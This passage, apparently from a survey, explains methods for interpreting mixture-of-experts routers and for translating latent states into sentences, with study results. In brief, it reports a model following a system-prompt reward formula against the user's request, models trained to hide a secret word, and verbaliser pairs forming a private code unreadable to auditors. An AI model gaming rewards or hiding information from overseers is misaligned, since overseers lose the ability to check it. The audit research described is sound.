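RouterInterp starts from an expert's margin, which is its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. If the margin mᵢ is positive, the router selects the expert. The method then estimates how much each active feature f contributes to the margin:

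c = z_f d_f · ∇mᵢ(x)

Here z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction, and ∇mᵢ(x) describes how the margin responds to small changes in the state. If an expert in gpt-oss-20b scores 2.0 and the fourth-highest of the others scores 1.7, the margin is 0.3. Removing a feature that contributes 0.5 to the margin should lower it to −0.2, and the expert would no longer be selected.

Lasy and colleagues rank features by how much more they contribute when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't, and keep the top 45 for each expert. For each feature, they collect two groups of passages where it is active, one in which the token went to the expert and one in which it went elsewhere. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both groups and writes one description of when the router selects the expert. Comparing the groups helps the model write a more specific description. If a bracket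 goes to the expert only after a function name in computer code, for example, the passages with brackets in ordinary prose are evidence that the description "brackets" is too broad.

### Experts with unrelated specialisms

Experts tend to respond to a mix of topics rather than to a single subject such as medicine or mathematics. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responds both to preprocessor directives, which are instructions to a compiler in C and C++ code, and to spices and herbs. Another responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised", and to electronic components, such as "diode".

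Random assignment would give about 16.6 clusters, so one expert's features are only somewhat more related than randomly chosen ones. Lasy and colleagues compare their result with a single cluster. That standard is strict, since even an expert devoted to medicine might have separate clusters for anatomy and diseases, but no ordinary subject includes both spices and preprocessor directives. The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of text through gpt-oss-20b, and most experts received tokens from each collection roughly in proportion to its size.

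They suggest two reasons for the mixing but haven't tested either. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The penalty for uneven use may also force a router to spread one subject's tokens over many experts, because a small batch of training text covers only a few subjects.

### What the scores mean

To score a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the highlighted tokens had gone to the expert. In the other 85, the expert had processed nothing and the highlighted tokens were random. The model had to decide which passages matched the description. Precision P is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, recall R is the share of the 15 that it finds, and F1 combines them:

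F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Basis for the answer | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has most impact | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always answering "yes" gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.15. The token statistics barely improve on this for gpt-oss-20b, so that model's router must respond to more than the token itself. The third method comes from Herbst and colleagues, who had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. They used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would already score 0.67.

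RouterInterp's scores are a clear improvement, but they leave much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, with 64 active features, its average precision was 0.47 and its average recall 0.64. For an expert with exactly these values, the model would find about 10 of the 15 passages, miss 5, and wrongly accept 11 of the other 85. That is 16 errors in 100. Always answering "no" would produce only 15 errors, but would have an F1 of zero because it finds none of the passages. The descriptions contain information, but they are a poor guide to individual decisions.

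Some of the errors may come from the model that reads the description. In a check on 150 examples, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86% of the time. The test also omits the difficult case of telling apart two tokens in the same passage when only one went to the expert.

A description may lose information that the features contain. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers that predicted expert choice from the feature activations had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.46 for the descriptions. The two tests differ, so these scores are only roughly comparable. In layer 16, the classifiers had their lowest score of the five layers tested (0.44), but the descriptions had one of their highest (0.52). A good score for a description therefore doesn't guarantee that the features behind it capture the routing well.

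### Predicting a route and stating its cause

Suppose a router sends tokens to an expert because they appear in comma-separated lists, and most spices in the test passages appear in ingredient lists. The description "spices and herbs" would score well, even though replacing "cumin" with "flour" would not change the route.

RouterInterp guards against this by estimating each feature's effect and by contrasting passages. But it extrapolates the effect from small changes, and Lasy and colleagues do not remove the features and rerun the model to check whether the router drops the expert. They note that the estimate ignores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and that removing a feature could change which other expert sets the threshold. The autoencoder also takes its input before the layer's attention step, while the router acts after it, so attention can add information from other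 tokens in between.

The finished description lists alternatives, such as injuries or electronic components, without identifying which one applied to a given token. A correct account of why the router chose an expert also doesn't explain what the expert then contributes. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) trained two designs on a task with known hidden causes. Routing was about equally informative about the causes in both designs, but removing one expert's slice affected fewer causes in the design that gave each expert its own output coordinates, so similar routing can have different consequences.

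### Paths through several experts

Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts a token visits is easier to interpret than any single expert. If spices and preprocessor directives go to the same expert in one layer but to different experts in the next, their paths differ. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to explain.

Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that took the same path through these experts often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish *grasa* (fat). In another model, colons took different paths in times of day, in computer code and before a list.

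They then grouped tokens in two ways, by the part of the state that can affect the router and by the remainder. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in both cases. But ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 different tokens when grouped by the first part and only 1.1 when grouped by the remainder, where groups were mostly one word repeated. The router therefore responds to something more abstract than the identity of the word.

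Several other studies support the idea that context shapes the route:

- *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found paths that mainly carried punctuation, names or verbs of speech, including in models with ordinary routing.
- *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" shared only 14% of its experts at the first step, though this is a single pair of phrases.
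- Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, compared the experts behind the same end-of-text token in solutions to ten mathematics problems. The most similar routes came from the same problem more than 95% of the time.

Small groups are more easily coherent. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than the number of tokens, so the groups that share a path can be small. The comparison with the remainder partly controls for this, but comparing single experts with paths would require groups of similar size. A path also records the choice of experts rather than causing it, since the router in layer 12 responds to the current state and not to a list of earlier experts. Ye and colleagues proved which part of the state can matter, but they leave interventions on it to future work. No experiment yet shows that a meaning such as "nutritional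 substances" causes those tokens to follow their path.

### Reading a reasoning state from routing records

In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used routing records to follow how a model reasons through competition mathematics. They began with a published method that relates a latent state to words the model could later produce. They merged the strongest word directions into 64 axes, then gave the axes labels such as "caution", "arithmetic" and "constraint". They call a state's readings on these axes J64.

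In 99.6% of cases where an axis had a high reading, none of its associated words appeared within eight tokens, so the readings do not simply repeat the text. Some axes are easier to interpret than others. The readings of 16 axes rose sharply where their words appeared, but 26 mark only the kind of text, such as digits. The names make the state easier to read but not more predictive, since 64 unnamed axes from a standard statistical method were about as good at picking out correct solutions.

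Calculating J64 requires running the finished text through the model again to get the latent states, but routing records are available as soon as the model has written the text. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a linear formula to estimate the 64 readings from how heavily the model had used each expert in three layers. Across eight combinations of model and setting, the median correlation between estimated and true readings ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Squaring these figures suggests that the records account for roughly half to three quarters of the variation on a typical axis.

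Pairing the readings with another run's routing record reduced the correlation to about zero, but that could happen simply because both reflect the question. In a stricter test on gpt-oss-20b, Chen and colleagues first subtracted what the solution's words and length could predict. Routing explained 8.2% of the remaining variation at low reasoning effort and 8.5% at medium effort. When they swapped routing records between attempts at the same question, these figures fell to 1.5% and 1.1%. The records therefore contain information about the individual attempt, although much of the original correlation may come from features also visible in the text.

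This estimate works backwards from the router's choices to the latent state. The router calculates its choices from that state, so they should contain some trace of it. An explanation of routing would have to show which part of the state produced the choice.

### Editing the router's choices

Chen and colleagues also changed the router's scores while gpt-oss-20b was solving problems. In one experiment, they raised the scores of experts whose output pushes the state towards splitting a problem into cases. Accuracy fell from 38% to zero, and 98% of the attempts reached the length limit. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts was just as harmful, so the loss of accuracy is little evidence of what the targeted experts do. But the targeted edit also produced long series of headings such as "Case 72", up to 100 in one attempt, while the 160 attempts with the unrelated edit contained none.

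In another experiment, they lowered the scores of five experts that the model used more in wrong solutions. Solutions became 46 tokens shorter, while an edit of the same strength to random experts made them 48 tokens longer. Accuracy on twelve problems rose slightly, from 38.0% to 40.6%, compared with 35.9% for the random edit. Only one of the five experts had the reading that Chen and colleagues associate with hesitating over a problem's requirements, so we can't confidently credit the benefit to that state.

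These edits show that the choice of experts affects the reasoning, but not why the router chose those experts. They also show that an expert's influence on the state can differ greatly from its predictive weight. The expert whose output most consistently pushed the state along the "hover" axis ranked only 80th of 96 by weight in the formula that estimates that axis.

### Large weights with small effects

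*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different kind of routing. A standard transformer adds the output of each step to a running total. In a network with block attention residuals, each step instead takes a learned weighted average of earlier states. Anyone can read these weights directly to see which earlier states the network draws on.

Javadov first examined an ordinary model in software that displays routing weights. The software gave the current state an average weight of 0.84 whatever the input, because the model had never learned to route. Displayed routing weights can therefore look informative even when they reflect nothing the model has learned.

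In a model trained with this routing, Javadov removed one group of earlier states at a time and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. The model had to find a value in a short list, with four possible answers. The last column shows how much the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability fell. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Earlier state | Step that uses it | Average weight | Fall without it |
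|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Feed-forward | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current block | Feed-forward | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Current block | Attention | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Last completed block | Attention | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. The last completed block had a noticeable weight but almost no effect. The experiment covers one small trained model that answered only 54% of the questions correctly, and another source may have compensated when Javadov removed the last completed block. Still, the results are a good reason to treat routing weights as hypotheses about each source's effect. The same caution applies to an expert's share in a mixture of experts.

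### Route-like states in ordinary transformers

A network without a built-in router might still use different methods for different inputs. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) introduces RouteBench to test for this. The model receives 32 examples, each a list of 24 numbers with a result, and predicts the result for a new list. In some problems only a few of the 24 numbers matter, in others the results contain extreme errors, and in others the nearest examples are the best guide. Each kind of problem suits a different statistical method. Zhang and Ma infer the model's "route" by finding which method's answer is closest to the model's own.

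They require three things of a route-like state. The route should change when the problem type changes but the format stays the same. It should remain stable when only the format changes. A targeted edit to the state should change the route without much damage to the answer.

A transformer with 306 million parameters did well on all three. Its route changed as expected in 85.9% of matched changes of problem type and stayed the same in 94.8% of format changes. A probe could recover the right route from its middle layers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.51 when Zhang and Ma shuffled the labels. They then copied the relevant part of the state from a problem with a different route:

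| Source of the copied part | Changed to the intended route | Answer quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with the intended route | 73.8% | 96.7% |
| Random problem | 18.7% | 92.8% |
| Problem with the same route as before | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| Problem with another wrong route | 24.5% | 91.9% |

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the intended change happened far more often than under any control. But a model's answer can move closer to one method's answer without the model using that method. When Zhang and Ma gradually increased the number of extreme errors, a smaller model shifted smoothly from one method to another, which looks more like blending the methods than switching between them. They limit their conclusions to models trained on this benchmark.

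They also trained mixture-of-experts models on the same problems. In the best match, 76.9% of expert choices fitted the method most associated with that expert. Even in a network with a built-in router, the experts need not correspond neatly to the methods a person would name.

### Sparse autoencoders for routing capsules

A sparse autoencoder could look for features in LatentRouter's capsules without labels. It would also avoid part of the ambiguity described earlier, in which different capsules give identical scores. Rotating every capsule and the autoencoder's dictionary in the same way would leave its activations and error unchanged. This doesn't hold for a map that stretches some directions, because training would then put more weight on reproducing those directions.

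The first requirement is data. MMR-Bench's 11,000 queries yield only 77,000 capsules, while Lasy and colleagues trained their OLMoE autoencoders on 100 million tokens. With OLMoE's dictionary and 32 active features, each feature would be active in about 75 capsules on average, compared with nearly 100,000 tokens in the OLMoE training data. A smaller dictionary and more queries would both help. The engineer wouldn't need to collect the models' answers to the new queries, because the autoencoder learns only from the capsules. About 14 million pictures with questions would supply 100 million capsules. Routing them would take roughly 14 minutes, plus the time to compute the embeddings. The queries should resemble those the router handles in use. As in the swap test described earlier, the engineer should begin with the initial capsules.

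The autoencoder must then preserve what matters for the decision. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues' autoencoders failed to reproduce 19% to 23% of the variation in the state. An error of that size might be harmless in a capsule, or it might remove the small difference that decides between two nearly tied models. The engineer could run the router with rebuilt capsules and count how often it makes the original choice. Suppose it does so for 96% of queries, but for 90% when the engineer replaces every capsule with the average capsule. Ten percentage points then depend on the capsules' contents, and the autoencoder has recovered only six of them. The engineer could also compare the quality forecasts, since even using the average capsule doesn't always change the choice.

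Finally, the engineer needs a causal check. LatentRouter is fast enough that the engineer can remove each feature and rerun the decision instead of estimating the effect. Testing 1,000 features on 10,000 queries would require 10 million decisions and take about ten minutes. The test would need the same controls as the swap test.

A feature that seems to represent print should also pass tests on real pictures. It should weaken when someone blurs the print on a receipt, and stay about the same when the tabletop changes colour. If removing the feature from the capsules and blurring the print both reduce model A's lead, the engineer has good evidence that print helped A in this trained router. If only blurring the print reduces the lead, the print may be affecting the choice through the record of similar past queries.

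## Translating latent states into sentences

A sparse autoencoder produces features that someone still has to name and combine. A verbaliser is a language model that does both in one step, taking another model's latent state as input and describing it in ordinary sentences. For the receipt's capsules, it might write "a printed document, with a question about a total". This would be much easier to use than a list of features, but a language model can also convincingly describe something the state doesn't contain.

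### Patchscopes and LatentQA

A language model converts every token of its input into a vector, so researchers can put a latent state in a token's place and ask the model what the state means. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two early methods that do this. One of them, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), copies one token's latent state into a second run of a language model, with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It needs no training if the same model produces and reads the state.

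LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a reading model to answer questions about latent states. For example, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its states during the conversation, and train the reading model to name the topic. This training works only where researchers already know the right answer.

### The natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that needs no known answers. It uses two language models. The verbaliser turns a latent state h into a written description z, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

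L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers rescale every state to length 1. If a state were (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returned (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the lower layers. A fresh copy writes nonsense when it receives a latent state, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of short texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text.

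In the main training, the verbaliser describes a batch of states and the reconstructor rebuilds the states from those descriptions. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that led to small errors more likely. A penalty keeps its language from drifting too far.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

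FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

Always guessing the mean state would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training on the summaries typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The descriptions also became more informative in five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The method was more impressive in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but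 the response had not.

### Editing a description

The reconstructor also makes a new kind of intervention possible. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it planned to rhyme with "rabbit", according to the description at the end of that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They rebuilt a state from each version of the description, calculated the difference Δ, and added it to the original state with strength α:

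new state = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly half. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced more odd numbers than a random change to the state did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

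These experiments support only the parts of a description that the researchers edited. The descriptions of the couplet also quoted a line that was not in the prompt, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

### Invented details

The verbaliser's descriptions can contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbaliser's claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and test their conclusions by other methods.

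This check covers only claims about the text, so it cannot verify the kind of claim that interests auditors most, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

More training doesn't seem to reduce confabulation. The rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that it rose in three open models as reconstruction improved. One might have expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

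*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a partial remedy. A short final round of training rewarded claims that a language model could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. Accuracy improved substantially, and only one of the other measures clearly worsened. Longer training with this reward made the descriptions vague. The reward also can't correct claims about the model's own processing, because the language model that checks the claims has nothing to compare them with.

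### Why reconstruction does not establish truth

Suppose a verbaliser has only two states to describe, one from a receipt and one from a beach photograph. It writes "a beach" for the receipt and "a receipt" for the beach. If the reconstructor has learned this code, it rebuilds both states perfectly even though both descriptions are false. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly, and reconstruction tests only whether it identifies the state.

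*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick the right state out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

A robustness test in August 2026 resembled the beach example. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They began by training one on sensible descriptions written by Claude and the other on descriptions they had told Claude to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the verbalisers' statements were plausible, meaning that they fitted the text.

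| | Sensible start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder therefore reconstructed states nearly as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One likely reason is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each sensible description, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

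Training removes words that don't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement can survive if it helps reconstruction. The results may be worse for small models. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 made plausible claims about themes 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time, even though its FVE was only 0.61.

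Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative:

grounding of claim c = r(z) − r(z with c replaced)

Here r measures how well the reconstructor rebuilds the state. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims by a published verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because a control test showed that the method often misses information the state contains. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the general subject seems to matter far more than the details.

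Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two models developed a private code, in which reconstruction depended on false words. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of those words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But this test could miss a code like the one in the beach example, because "une plage" would identify the receipt as well as "a beach" does.

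Squared error can also fail to reward true information. Suppose one number in a state is always 2 for flat receipts, and either 1 or 3 with equal probability for creased ones. The best guess is 2 in both cases, so adding "creased" to the description can't reduce the average error. *Understanding Confabulation* identifies this as a general limitation of the method.

### Making states easier to read

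Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the training of the model under study instead of the verbaliser. Simple linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from the latent state, and training adds their error to the model's usual loss with weight w:

L = L_model + w · L_classifiers

In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then almost always described the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 0.06 to 0.44. Separate probes were more reliable than the verbaliser's text, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

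A developer could add to LatentRouter's five losses a similar one for the amount of print. That amount would then be easy to decode from the capsules, but the router might still not use it. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the state that held the chosen facts barely affected the model's behaviour. The method also requires further training, so it can't explain an existing router without changing it.

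### Whose knowledge the description contains

A verbaliser might also infer the original text from the state and answer from its own general knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a language model only the text and the question, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1, this baseline averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LatentQA's reader and well above Patchscopes' 38%. For Ministral, another open model, it beat both. High scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything about the model it is reading.

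They then taught a model biographies of invented people. When the details matched what a person's name suggested, LatentQA's reader named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details between people, this fell to 3%. They also taught the biographies to the reader but not to the model under study. A faithful reader should have found none of the biographical details in that model's states, but LatentQA's reader gave the invented answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Lucky guesses could account for some of these, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

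More recent experiments show that verbalisers can recover information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", without using it. Verbalisers trained on the original models produced the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They produced different words for the same text depending on which model had processed it, so they can't have inferred the word from the text alone. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between a model's states and those of its original version.

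These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who tested older methods. A secret that shapes everything a model writes is also probably easier to find than one fact about a person.

### An influence missing from the descriptions

A description explains a decision only if it conveys which influences changed it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood asked two open models for opinions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people chose option C. Sood then trained a simple classifier to recover three facts from the descriptions.

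On international survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the pressure with at least 0.81, where there was enough data to measure it. But it scored about 0.6 on whether the pressure had changed the answer, barely above chance. Knowing the answer alone was about as useful for this as the whole description.

The latent states contained more information than the descriptions. For statements about what most people chose, a linear probe on the states scored 0.859, compared with 0.577 for the description. Sood also added to each description a sentence that correctly stated whether the pressure had changed the answer. This improved reconstruction no more than a false sentence did, so the training did not reward the verbaliser for including the fact.

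The classifier used only words and pairs of words, so it may have missed subtler clues. It also did much better on a second dataset with just 32 distinct claims. Still, a verbaliser for routing capsules could fail in the same way. Its output might correctly mention dense text and model A without indicating whether the text affected the choice.

### Tying the words to the state

Developers can also restrict the words a verbaliser can use. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises emotions from action units, which are individual facial movements such as raising the cheeks. A network estimates an activation between 0 and 1 for each unit and predicts the emotion from these values. A small language model then writes a rationale that names the units.

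At first, the researchers trained the language model to name the active units. When they set a relevant unit's activation to zero, the unit disappeared from the rationale only 6% of the time. The language model had learned which units usually occur together and with which emotions, so it kept naming the unit.

The researchers then added a quantity to the score that determines how likely the language model is to write each unit's name:

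bₖ = β · min(zₖ − ½, 0)

Here zₖ is the unit's activation and β sets the strength of the constraint. At an activation of 0.9, bₖ is zero and nothing changes. At an activation of zero, bₖ is −β/2, which for β = 10 would divide the odds of writing the name by about 148.

With the constraint, a removed unit disappeared from the rationale 62% of the time. Removing an irrelevant unit left the relevant ones in the rationale 64% of the time. The first figure is well below 100% partly because a unit can disappear only if the rationale originally named it. An ordinary language model that received the units as text scored 0.57 and 0.72 on similar measures, so the constraint's main advantage is a direct link to the latent state rather than better scores.

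This link guarantees less than Huynh and colleagues' phrase "faithful by construction" might suggest. It makes the system very unlikely to name an inactive unit, but doesn't ensure that the system names every active one or that the named units determined the predicted emotion. A separate loss trains the prediction to depend on the units that a causal graph lists for each emotion, even if the graph is wrong. With a graph learned from noisy data, only 24% of the units the system relied on were active in the face, compared with 59% with a graph based on an established coding system.

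The wording can also be wrong. One typical rationale lists units 26, 12 and 24 as "characteristic of happiness", but the coding system's standard pattern for happiness is units 6 and 12.

Routing capsules have no named units, so someone would have to find features in them and establish what those features represent before a developer could apply this method.

### Reasoning Capsules

Shan and colleagues instead train latent states to be translatable from the start. Their language model produces two Reasoning Capsules in place of a written plan, then writes out the calculation and the answer. The loss has two parts:

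L = L_exec + λL_recon

L_exec penalises mistakes in the calculation and answer. L_recon penalises a small decoder's errors in reproducing a written plan from the capsules alone. λ is 0.5. OpenAI's o3 wrote the plans used in training. With a small Llama model, accuracy on school arithmetic was 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary written reasoning.

The second loss is a good reason to expect that the capsules contain something about the plan, which routing capsules lack. But Shan and colleagues also claim that "decoded plans remain faithful", and their evidence for this is thin. They show one decoded plan, a sensible, shorter version of the original plan for a problem about a spelling contest. One success doesn't show how often the decoder is wrong, and a decoder trained on plans could write a sensible one even if the model solved the problem another way.

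They also list the words most closely associated with the capsules across 200 problems, mostly words such as "Plan" and "Calculate" for the first capsule, and line breaks and arithmetic signs for the second. These would suit almost any arithmetic problem, so they give little information about the plan for a particular one.

While writing the calculation, the model attended much more to the capsules than to the question (0.745 against 0.121). This suggests that it used the capsules, but not that it followed the decoded plan. Shan and colleagues could have tested whether it followed the plan by giving it capsules from a problem with a different plan and checking whether the calculation changed to match, but they report no such intervention.

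The same training would be hard to apply to a router because it would need a written reason for every training query, and nobody knows the router's reasons in advance. If people or another model supplied them, the decoder would learn to produce the expected reasons, much like the system in Jacovi and Goldberg's example that learns to imitate human explanations.

### What a verbaliser for routing capsules would have to show

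LatentRouter's capsules don't come from a language model, so there is no obvious model to copy for use as a verbaliser. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses small adapters to convert the states of different language models into input for one shared reader. Its results are competitive with those of methods in which each model describes its own states. An engineer might try the same with capsules. But when Li and colleagues used LatentQA to have Ministral read Llama's states, Ministral answered at most 20% of questions correctly on any topic.

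If the engineer built such a verbaliser, its sentences should change when the capsules change. If the receipt's capsules produce "dense print", swapping in a chart's capsules should produce a description of the chart, while swapping in another receipt's should change the sentence little. The engineer could also edit the sentence, rebuild the capsules from it, and run the router. If changing "dense print" to "no print" reduces model A's lead more than an unrelated edit of similar size does, that is evidence that the router uses what the sentence describes. The reconstructor should be trained separately from the verbaliser, to guard against the two sharing a private code.

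The sentences should also help someone predict which model the router will choose for new queries. As in the swap test, the engineer should use the initial capsules, because a description of later ones could reveal the chosen model.

Finally, a reader given the descriptions should predict the router's choices better than a reader given only the query. The initial capsules contain no information about the picture that the query lacks, but they may show which information the router has extracted. For a fair comparison, both readers need the same examples of the router's past choices. Otherwise, the descriptions might help only because the verbaliser has learned that the router usually prefers model A.

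The results might look like these invented ones:

| Information given to the reader | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Query | 62% |
| Query and a description written from the query alone | 63% |
| Query and a description of another query's capsules | 61% |
| Query and a description of its own capsules | 71% |

Here the capsule descriptions close about 24% of the gap between the query-only reader and perfect prediction. The second row shows that an extra description contributes little by itself, and the third shows that the description has to match the query. If all four figures were close to 62%, the descriptions might still read well, but the user would learn no more about the router's choice with them than from the query alone.
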